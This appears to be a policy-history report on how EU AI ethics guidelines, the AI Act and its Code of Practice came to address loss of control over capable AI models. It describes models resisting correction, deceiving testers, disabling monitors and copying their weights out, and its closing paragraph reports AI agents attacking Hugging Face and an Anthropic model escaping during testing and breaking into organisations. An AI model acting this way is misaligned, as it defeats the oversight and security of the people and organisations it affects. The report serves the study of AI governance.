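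| Disagreement | Members had not agreed and invited comments | Some take the examples seriously, but many others find them unrealistic |

The final paragraph does not name anyone to carry out the regular assessments. It also gives no reason why a capable machine might be hard to control, whereas the draft gave readers enough to begin working one out. The words "some" and "many others" suggest that the sceptics outnumbered the worried members, but the group adopted the text without a vote, so nobody can check.

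The group's edit partly resembles one that MEPs had made two years before, when they cut the warning about losing control but added a demand for human control at all times. The expert group also dropped its account of how people might fail to stay in charge, but its members still wanted human control. They made human agency and oversight the first of their seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and under technical safety they included a fallback plan for when a system goes wrong.

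### Who objected to it?

Metzinger (2019) criticised the guidelines in slides dated 19 March, the day of the group's last meeting before it delivered them. By his count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. He called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and short-sighted, and listed general AI and artificial consciousness among the issues they left unsolved. In a newspaper article that April, he wrote that the guidelines ignored long-term risks altogether, according to excerpts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. That is an exaggeration, since a paragraph on those risks survived. In the same article, he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

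Häggström, the Swedish statistician who had debated Pinker in Brussels, had followed the alignment argument closely and helped with the text from outside the group. In his blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published the day after the guidelines, Häggström (2019) wrote that he and Metzinger had worked together on some wording towards the end, and that none of it survived. He shared Metzinger's view that companies use debates about ethics to delay regulation.

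The most detailed report was *No red lines*, by the German journalists Klöver and Fanta, who had interviewed Metzinger and other members. It contains two stories about deletions, which should be kept distinct.

One is about "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out completely. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, to draw some up. They held workshops and proposed several, including citizen scoring and automatic identification by facial recognition. Industry members then pressed successfully for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope led this effort. The lobbyist declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl, who came from different parts of the group, therefore both described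 industry pressure.

The other story is about the long-term passage. Klöver and Fanta reported that the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and Floridi, neither of whom represented a company, had threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. The article does not quote either of them or identify who described the threat.

Klöver and Fanta also wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", and quoted a footnote as all that remained. The final guidelines contain both that footnote and the paragraph it belongs to. This mistake makes the article a less reliable guide to the text, though it doesn't show that the interviews were wrong. AlgorithmWatch, the German organisation that published the article's English translation, has not advocated for long-term concerns. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argued that abstract talk of humanity's survival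 looks neutral but directs attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify.

In May 2019, Floridi published his own account of the guidelines, *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He defended them against critics who found them weak or too general, and cited Metzinger's newspaper article as one of the criticisms. He did not mention the long-term passage or any threat to leave, but this neither confirms nor refutes the report, because the paper was a two-page comment about other matters. Dignum does not appear to have replied to the report in public.

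The threat would fit what Floridi had been writing about superintelligence since 2015. He held his opinion for philosophical reasons, which he had published at length. He also disclosed in the same comment that Google Europe, whose parent company had a seat in the group, had funded some of his research, which might lead some readers to suspect that industry had the passage removed. Google would be an odd company to suspect, though, because it owned DeepMind, whose co-founder Legg had written a thesis on superintelligent machines.

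Parts of Floridi's comment could have come from someone on the other side of the debate. He wrote that people should not settle by trial and error which decisions to hand over to AI, or how to control and correct it, and that "innovate first, fix later" could be a very serious mistake. Bostrom would have agreed, because people will not get a second try if a machine can prevent them from correcting it. Floridi does not give this reason.

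Smuha's account differs from Metzinger's on where the group divided. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she wrote that no subject caused as much discussion as general AI and artificial moral agents, which the members debated until the last hour of the last meeting. She added that the dividing lines on the most controversial points often did not follow the stakeholder groups. She wrote in her own name, but she had organised the work and defended it against the charge of ethics-washing, which gave her a motive to make the process look fair. However, she was present for the debate, and her account does not contradict the report that two academics led the opposition.

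The two accounts can also both be true. Industry members had little to gain from a warning about their products' successors and may well have been glad to see it shortened, even if professors argued for the cut. The record doesn't support applying the explanation for the red lines to the long-term passage, though readers of Metzinger's article might easily do so.

According to Smuha, most members accepted that people should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were examples of such risks. This helps explain the final text, where the agreed point is in the paragraph and the disputed examples are in the footnote.

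### Three worries in one list

The draft put machine consciousness, artificial moral agents and systems that resist correction under one heading and introduced them in one sentence, which probably caused some of the trouble. An objection to any of them became an objection to the whole passage. A member who considered machine consciousness a confusion, or held that only humans can be moral agents, might still have worried that a capable system would resist correction.

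The list reflects Metzinger's interests. His European charter had given far more space to artificial suffering than to loss of control. The draft's note on consciousness warns of "potentially large amounts of suffering" in machines and mentions laboratories in France, the United States and Japan that aim to build conscious ones. Other members had also worked on the passage, so he may not have chosen the examples alone.

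The Roboethics Roadmap had similarly tied loss of control to consciousness in 2006, though it proposed postponing such subjects, while Metzinger wanted people to take them seriously. Klöver and Fanta, who were sympathetic to Metzinger, described his scenarios as ones "known from science fiction", in which systems become independent and develop their own consciousness or morality. Metzinger conceded to them that these scenarios were very unlikely.

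A plainer passage might have fared better. The members could have written that a system may pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers did not intend, and that people should make sure they can still stop it. Floridi could have signed that without contradicting anything he had published. This is a guess, since the meeting was closed, and people who have decided that a subject is science fiction may object to any mention of it.

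### Consensus, a deadline and more than 500 comments

The group's rules of procedure called for consensus. Members could vote only if they failed to reach it, and anyone who disagreed could decline to sign and could publish a dissenting opinion. Dignum and Floridi therefore had no formal veto, but a threat to resign would have been powerful. The Commission wanted a European position to present to the world, and losing two of the group's best-known academics would have spoiled the launch.

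Floridi and Dignum had more standing than their two seats suggest, because the draft's five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently) came from AI4People, a project both had worked on. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), who included Dignum and the roboticist Raja Chatila, had condensed earlier lists of principles into these five in *AI4People*. If Floridi and Dignum had walked out, they would have been disowning guidelines built on their own framework.

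Metzinger too could have refused to sign, or written a dissent about what the text left out, but neither he nor any other member did. Perhaps he thought the guidelines, which he considered the best available, were worth more than one paragraph. Consensus also favours members who want a text to contain less, because it is usually easier to sign a text with a paragraph one finds too short than one with a paragraph one finds absurd.

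The group was also short of time. It first met on 28 June 2018 and had nine months to write the guidelines while preparing a second report on policy and investment. It published the draft on 18 December. According to the page for the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), the public consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments. The timetable in Metzinger's slides gave 14 February, less than two weeks later, as the date for agreement in principle on the first two chapters, which included the long-term passage. The members were to finish on 18 and 19 March and deliver the guidelines on 20 March.

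The group's members were still arguing about general AI on 19 March, more than a month after their February target and with one day left. People short of time tend to settle on wording that commits nobody, as a call for regular assessment does. More time might not have helped, however. Smuha thought the members gradually came to understand each other and agree on more subjects, but after nine meetings they still disagreed on this one.

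The expert group had hoped that the public would help, but Smuha reported that the comments on general AI and moral agents contradicted each other more blatantly than those on any other subject and merely reproduced the split inside the group. Some people also found the tone too negative, and others found it too optimistic. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, complained that a negative tone would put European students off careers in AI, and said the guidelines should not encourage "alarmists" to delay progress. It was commenting on the whole draft rather than on the long-term passage.

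The summary of CSER's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes proposals to learn from the cybersecurity community and promote a culture of responsibility. It does not defend the passage, although one might have expected that from the Cambridge centre that Price, Rees and Tallinn had founded. Companies could follow these practical proposals, and the centre may have judged that they had a better chance of being accepted.

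The group did change the guidelines where comments agreed. Several people had asked what to do when principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. It includes the rule that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, nobody should go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides but regretted that the guidelines no longer had any non-negotiable red lines.

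A more innocent explanation is that the passage did not suit the document. The Commission had asked for guidance that people who develop or use AI could put into practice, and Smuha presented the guidelines as an attempt to go beyond lists of principles. In the communication reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019), the Commission reported that stakeholders had welcomed the guidelines' practical nature. A bank checking its credit-scoring software can do nothing about self-improving general AI. But this explains moving the subject elsewhere better than it explains calling it unrealistic, and the guidelines also covered autonomous weapons, which are also irrelevant to such a bank.

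### What came from roboethics?

Several members had worked on the ethics of robots. Chatila had signed the open letter against electronic personhood. Aimee van Wynsberghe had studied care robots and helped to found the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, had written about robots and moral status. He mentioned his membership of the group when the draft came out (Coeckelbergh (2019), in *AI HLEG ethics guidelines draft published*). *Virginia Dignum*, a profile on the OECD's AI website, lists Dignum as a member of the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems.

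The group included people from robot ethics, but none of the published accounts records which side Chatila, van Wynsberghe or Coeckelbergh took in this argument. Chatila had signed a letter against ideas about robots "distorted by Science-Fiction", but this is weak evidence that he was a sceptic, because Nevejans organised that letter and took loss of control seriously. Floridi, one of the two reported opponents, had never belonged to Veruggio's network.

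The textual link is better documented, though it runs through another body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. In March 2018 this group published a statement on AI and robotics, which Smuha called the expert group's first theoretical input. A representative of the ethics group presented the statement at the expert group's first meeting in June, and members built on it afterwards. The European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a record of a consultation with churches and humanist organisations, also lists the statement among the starting points and notes that a member of the ethics group attended the expert group's meetings. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already described the statement as the cornerstone of the coming guidelines three months before the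 expert group existed. TU Delft is the university where the statement's rapporteur, Jeroen van den Hoven, taught.

Much of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) would have been familiar to Veruggio. The group's fifteen members argued that only human beings can be autonomous in the ethical sense, because autonomy means setting one's own norms and goals, and they put the word in quotation marks whenever they applied it to machines. They held that nobody can shift moral responsibility to technology, and they endorsed meaningful human control, which campaigners had first proposed for weapons. They also complained that people lacked an overview of the systems likely to appear "in the next decade", the same time span the Roadmap had covered.

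They also noticed developments that might have led them to the alignment argument. They mentioned an AI at Google that reportedly built other AI better and faster than people could, and a program that had taught itself chess to championship level in four hours. They wrote that some systems do things their designers did not foresee, and they wanted systems to be transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene or switch them off. They then turned to responsibility, democracy and privacy, and did not discuss superintelligence or ask whether a system might have a reason to resist being switched off.

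An expert group that starts from such a statement accepts a definition that makes an artificial moral agent nearly a contradiction in terms. This may be part of why the example of artificial moral agents caused so much trouble. The definition does not rule out the example about general AI, because a machine can keep people from correcting it whether or not philosophers call it autonomous.

It is harder to show that these ideas came from roboethics. Veruggio, Operto, Tamburrini and Capurro were not among the fifteen members, and the statement does not refer to the Roadmap. It does cite the Parliament's report on robotics and mention the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, so the members knew the later debate. The view that people alone are responsible for machines is much older than roboethics and common among European lawyers and philosophers. The ETHICBOTS researchers, the ethics group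 and the expert group all relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so two of them could have separately drawn this view from it.

The statement described the Asilomar principles, several of which concern long-term risk, as one of the leading initiatives for responsible AI, so it was not hostile to people who worried about superintelligence. The best evidence that the first input did not settle the matter is that Metzinger and others got the draft passage into print six months later.

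In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background in 2020, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh reviewed the Commission's White Paper on AI, a set of policy proposals from February of that year. They called the expert group's few ethicists "nothing but a fig leaf" and complained that the Commission had not consulted the group on the paper or even sent its members a copy. They criticised the division of AI into high-risk and low-risk sectors, because software made for one purpose easily ends up being used for another. They also objected that the Commission had left out autonomous weapons and ignored a proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. They did not mention general AI, although a year earlier Metzinger had argued about it until the last hour.

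## How did general-purpose models and loss of control enter the AI Act?

General-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act mainly through a dispute about which company should have to comply with it. Loss of control was added near the end, in words the negotiators took from an international declaration. The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 and its proposal for a law in April 2021 contained no specific rule for either. Yet by August 2025 most of the leading AI companies had promised the Commission they would check their most capable models for tendencies such as resisting changes to their goals.

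### A law that asks what a product is for

In the White Paper, the Commission proposed strict rules only for AI that met two conditions. It had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use had to be risky too. A hospital's appointment system would normally meet only the first condition. The Commission also wrote that humans "determine and programme the goals" of an AI system. This is true, but it leaves out the possibility that they programme the wrong goals, which is where the alignment argument starts.

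Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background that the White Paper's best idea was to assess risky AI before it was sold. They also objected that software drifts from one use to another. This objection applied to general-purpose AI too, though they did not use the term.

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified each system mainly by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider supplies it for. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the proposal's wording came from a 2008 decision on product safety. Under product safety law, the manufacturer of a lift or a toy checks it against the requirements for that kind of product and attaches a CE mark, and national inspectors can take unsafe products off the market. Software for sorting job applications would be high-risk, because recruitment was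 on the Commission's list of high-risk uses. Its provider would have to manage risks, document the training data and make human oversight possible, but the provider of a spam filter would not.

The Commission derived these requirements from the expert group's ethics guidelines. The group's demand for human control entered the law as a requirement that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. But this requirement applied only to the listed uses, and the drafters, like the roboethicists before them, assumed that a stop button would keep working once installed.

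The Commission limited the list to uses whose risks had already materialised or probably would in the near future, which resembles the Roboethics Roadmap's ten-year limit. However, officials did imagine odd scenarios to explain a proposed ban on manipulative AI, such as an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers work dangerously long hours and a talking doll that dares a child to do risky things. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought these examples bordered on the fantastical. The ban covered only systems that someone deliberately used to distort people's behaviour, so it probably would not have covered a system that learned to manipulate people because of a badly chosen objective.

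### Why a language model did not fit

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 can translate a menu, write an advertisement or summarise a job application. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared the attempt to regulate such systems by intended purpose to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

If a small firm pays for access to a language model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it chose the purpose. It must then document training data it has never seen. The company that trained the model could answer questions about the data but has no duty to, because it never said the model was for recruitment.

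Loss of control fits even less well into a system that regulates AI by its intended purpose. If a very capable model had a reason to resist correction, it would be dangerous whether its maker meant it for recruitment or for poetry, so a regulator who looked only at purposes would miss the danger.

Researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, including Whittlestone, Maas and Ó hÉigeartaigh, raised general-purpose systems and alignment with the Commission in August 2021. These three had each written about bridging near-term and long-term AI ethics. The group's *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone et al., 2021) advised the Commission to deal with high-risk uses of general-purpose systems before those systems dominated the market. It also suggested adding "specification, assurance and alignment" to the article on robustness, and a mechanism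 that stops a system when its inputs or outputs leave a safe range. The final article does not include the word "alignment", although accepting these proposals did not require any opinion on superintelligence.

### Out of the law and back in

The rule for general-purpose AI changed several times before the final agreement.

| Date | Text | Duties of the company that makes a general-purpose system or model |
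|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific ones |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency draft | None, unless it specifies a purpose |
| May 2022 | French presidency draft | Some high-risk requirements, if others may use the system for high-risk purposes |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk requirements, once the Commission has worked out how to apply them |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate duties for foundation models |
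| December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for all models, and more for those with systemic risk |

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, where the country holding the six-month presidency drafts compromises. Slovenia's draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose and that selling or using them should not trigger any requirement. In a Council of the EU progress report, the presidency explained that the maker of such a system may have little influence over what others build with it. This exemption follows from the logic of product safety, but perversely, a company could avoid the rules by selling a system that does many things instead of one.

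France reversed the approach on 13 May 2022. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the new draft would have made providers of general-purpose systems meet some requirements before selling them and help their customers comply. Minutes of a Council meeting four days later show that some governments welcomed this and others wanted general-purpose AI left out altogether.

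The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. It asked lawmakers to cover them by default and to have an outside body check them before sale. Jaan Tallinn, a member of the expert group, had helped to found the institute, which had drawn up the Asilomar principles and was best known for its concern about existential risk. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) lists anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that had told someone to commit suicide, but not loss of control. The paper comes closest to the alignment argument when it remarks that these systems often surprise their developers. GPT-3, for example, had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs.

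The institute took its main economic argument, that small firms could not carry the burden alone, from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation. Virginia Dignum had co-founded ALLAI with two other members of the expert group, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Catelijne Muller. Dignum had reportedly threatened to leave the expert group over its passage on long-term risk, but people worried about superintelligence were now relying on ALLAI's argument. The institute may have chosen its arguments tactically, but they were still good reasons to regulate the models.

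The large American companies opposed rules for general-purpose systems. Google told the Commission that these systems "are not themselves high-risk", and Microsoft saw no need for a section on them. In September 2022 the US government also objected, in a paper that called the proposed duties very burdensome and sometimes impossible to fulfil. These documents appear in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Microsoft argued that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose. This was partly right, given how the Commission had written those requirements, but it is a better reason to write different rules for models than to have none.

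The Council of the EU agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the press release reproduced in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the impact and specified how they would apply. Corporate Europe Observatory expected that process to take at least a year and a half.

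### What changed after ChatGPT

The Parliament had not yet decided how to regulate general-purpose systems. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk, while groups further to the right wanted to put the duties on whoever adapted a system to a particular purpose. By mid-January 2023, members had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI, 56% of them with companies and trade associations. Google had the most, with 28. These figures are incomplete because most members did not have to report their meetings.

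In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell, Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. This time the institute did ask whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. Twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act replied in April. They found parts of the letter alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and promised rules designed for such models. Catelijne Muller told the German Bundestag that the new language models and several open letters had led to a more critical view of general-purpose AI.

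Critics of the pause letter wanted the models regulated too. Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google had dismissed after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, signed a joint brief described in Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation said people should work on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype", according to the foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Gebru and Russell disagreed about what was wrong with the models, but both wanted the makers to have legal duties. This was close to the incompletely theorised agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended two years earlier.

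On 14 June, the Parliament voted to call large models trained on broad data "foundation models" and to require their providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers would also have had to give each model an appropriate level of "corrigibility". Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The term was probably the most direct reference to their work in any version of the Act, but the Parliament did not define it, and the final text omits it.

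A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) cited warnings by AI pioneers as a reason for a strong law, but still described the law's purpose as steering AI away from "ongoing and growing harms".

### The quarrel of November 2023

About 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. One of the people behind it was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral AI, a new French developer of language models. After French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation", according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

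In November the three governments proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Their argument that the law should regulate applications, not the technology itself, repeated the principle of intended purpose. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blames their resistance on Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose chief executives had travelled to Europe to meet politicians. Lobbying by these companies explains only part of the resistance, because the governments also wanted to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

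The last round of talks began on 6 December, and the argument was still about how to divide responsibility among the companies involved. In a note prepared for the talks, the Council of the EU presidency explained that both the Council's article and the Parliament's were meant to make that division fairer. Open-source developers were another concern, and the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) would have exempted models with publicly available weights from many of the rules. The deal that negotiators reached late on 8 December kept binding duties, against the wishes of the three governments, but reserved the heavier ones for the most capable models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

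The negotiators also changed the definition of an AI system. In Slovenia's draft, a system worked out how to achieve "human-defined objectives". In the final Act, the objectives may be explicit or implicit, and a recital adds that they may differ from the system's intended purpose. The new definition follows one that the OECD had just adopted, so the change is not evidence that the negotiators were thinking about alignment. But it allows for a system that pursues an objective nobody wrote down, a possibility the Commission had overlooked in 2020.

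### Counting computation instead of purposes

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research before putting them on the market. According to *Recital 111*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market.

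Capability is hard to measure, so the legislators added a simple test. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have these high capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). Engineers often estimate this total for a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴, which is just below the threshold, and twice as much text would put the model above it. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

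The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The legislators therefore let the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it, and a company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is an exception. For this report, the important change is that the rules now apply even if a company has not said what its model is for.

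All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the firms that build on them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. The extra duties for models with systemic risk are to:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission and national authorities;
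- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* adds that the evaluation should take place particularly before the company first puts the model on the market. That is a sensible time to look for most faults, but it would be too late if a model escaped control during training.

### Where the words on control came from

Loss of control appears in recital 110, which lists systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 110* mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and attributes the concern to unnamed "international approaches". It also lists help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and interference with critical infrastructure. The list also includes models that make copies of themselves, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*.

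The phrase about control matches the Bletchley Declaration word for word. Twenty-eight countries and the EU had agreed to that declaration at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. Much of the rest of the list closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days before the summit. The negotiators finished the Act five weeks after the summit, so they could use wording that France, Germany and Italy had already accepted elsewhere. That they did so is an inference from the texts and dates, but the identical wording is hard to explain otherwise.

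The recital is plainer than the passage the expert group fought over, and it leaves out artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improvement. Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but do not impose duties. The Act's articles require companies to deal with systemic risks, but they do not name loss of control as one of them.

### The Code of Practice

The duty to assess systemic risk was too general for a company to follow without further instructions, so the Act provided for a code of practice. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to write it and invited comments from about a thousand participants. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in early 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

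Nine experts wrote the chapter on safety and security. Three of them chaired the working groups: Bengio, who had signed the pause letter; Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Several of the others worked on AI safety and governance. In the expert group, by contrast, 52 people had needed to agree on every paragraph. By 2025, the nine experts could also study actual models instead of imagining them.

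The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to assess loss of control as one of four risks for each model with systemic risk. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination. Signatories must still consider risks to fundamental rights, but they no longer have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk in every case.

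In the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in goals, and power-seeking. Omohundro had predicted several of these tendencies in 2007.

Suppose a signatory has trained a model that can work alone on software for days. The company must describe how people might lose control of the model and test both what it can do and what it tends to do. Testers might give it a task that it could finish more easily by disabling a monitoring program. The company must then compare the results with risk levels it set beforehand, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold back the model. The suggested safeguards include making the model's written reasoning easier to check and defending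 against a model that tries to undermine other safeguards. Before releasing the model, the company must send the AI Office a report justifying the release. If the model later copied its own weights out of the company's computers, the company would normally have five days to report it.

This procedure gives more weight to the alignment argument than anything else the EU had adopted. Its weakness is that each company defines its own risk levels. The Code requires these levels to be measurable but sets no common limit on how likely loss of control may be. There is also no agreed test for a model's tendencies, since a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested.

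By August 2025, the companies that had signed the Code included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which the French and German governments had tried to shield from binding rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the same legal duties.

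### From 2025 to the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

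The Commission had meanwhile proposed amending the Act in November 2025, chiefly to simplify it and delay the high-risk rules. One amendment would have the AI Office, rather than 27 sets of national authorities, supervise systems made by the same company as the model inside them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. This division of powers was still open in April 2026, when the presidency asked governments for room to negotiate on it and four other subjects, according to a Council of the EU (2026) document. Loss of control was not among the other four, which were new prohibitions, the definition of safety components, the labelling of AI-generated material and a deadline for national test environments.

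The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models deal mostly with who counts as a provider. A firm that modifies someone else's model, for instance, generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Companies have to consult the Code for instructions on testing whether people could lose control of a model.

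## What did the gap cost European policy after 2023?

The roboethicists' silence about loss of control may have harmed EU policy, but nobody can show that it did much harm. Four facts could be cited as evidence that it did. The AI Act exempts research and testing, so its rules may not cover the most capable models while they are still in the laboratory. The EU wrote its rules on general-purpose models late. The Commission has fewer specialists than the British government, and other countries led the first international talks on AI safety.

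The EU did fall short on most of these points, but it is much harder to show that roboethicists could have prevented it. Their most plausible way to influence the law was through the expert group, whose guidelines the Commission used in drafting its 2021 proposal. If the field had spent the decade before 2018 studying machines that resist correction, the group might have agreed on a plain passage about badly chosen objectives, and officials might then have turned it into a legal duty.

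The table puts the best-supported cost first.

| Alleged cost | Did the EU fall short? | Would engaged roboethicists have made a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, though lawyers dispute by how much | Possibly |
| Time | Yes, by two or three years | Probably a few months |
| Expertise | Yes, compared with Britain | Slowly, by training specialists |
| Influence | Only in part | Probably not |

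### Models that nobody has sold yet

Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, contains two exemptions for research. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second is broader and covers "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", except for testing "in real world conditions".

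Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, lets its own engineers use it from February and sells it to European customers from August. The EU AI Act probably exempts the training and clearly applies once sales begin. Lawyers disagree about whether it applies in the months in between, when the company may have a more capable model than any on sale. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

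The legislators tried to explain the boundary in a recital, and each side can quote it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* contains three relevant statements:

- A company's duties do not apply when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation".
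- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities".

The word "always" suggests that the most capable models lose the exception for internal use. But if a model still in research does not count as a general-purpose model, it cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so "always" would not apply to it. The negotiators may have added these sentences at different times without reconciling them.

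Pistillo argues for a broad reading of the Act. A company puts a system into service when it first supplies the system to a user in the EU or starts using it there itself. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its maker has built it into such a system. A company that gave its Paris office an unreleased coding agent would therefore have to meet the duties for models. The broad exemption would cover only the period before the company's own staff started using the agent. Pistillo adds that a narrow reading would oddly cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most powerful model.

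The narrower exemption depends on what counts as scientific research, which the Act does not define. Pistillo borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Research for a product, by contrast, can take up a whole factory. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, but using a large model to improve the next commercial one would not. Pistillo concedes that scale is an imperfect test, since physicists at CERN do pure science on an enormous scale, and calls the question open.

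This argument is weaker for American companies. A firm that kept its newest model in San Francisco, away from European staff, might never put it into service in the EU, though the Act could still apply if people in Europe used the model's output. The argument is also weaker for a safety test than for a coding agent, because the broad exemption lists testing.

### The first investigations

The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. An unreleased OpenAI research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, according to Lawfare's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and broke into three organisations.

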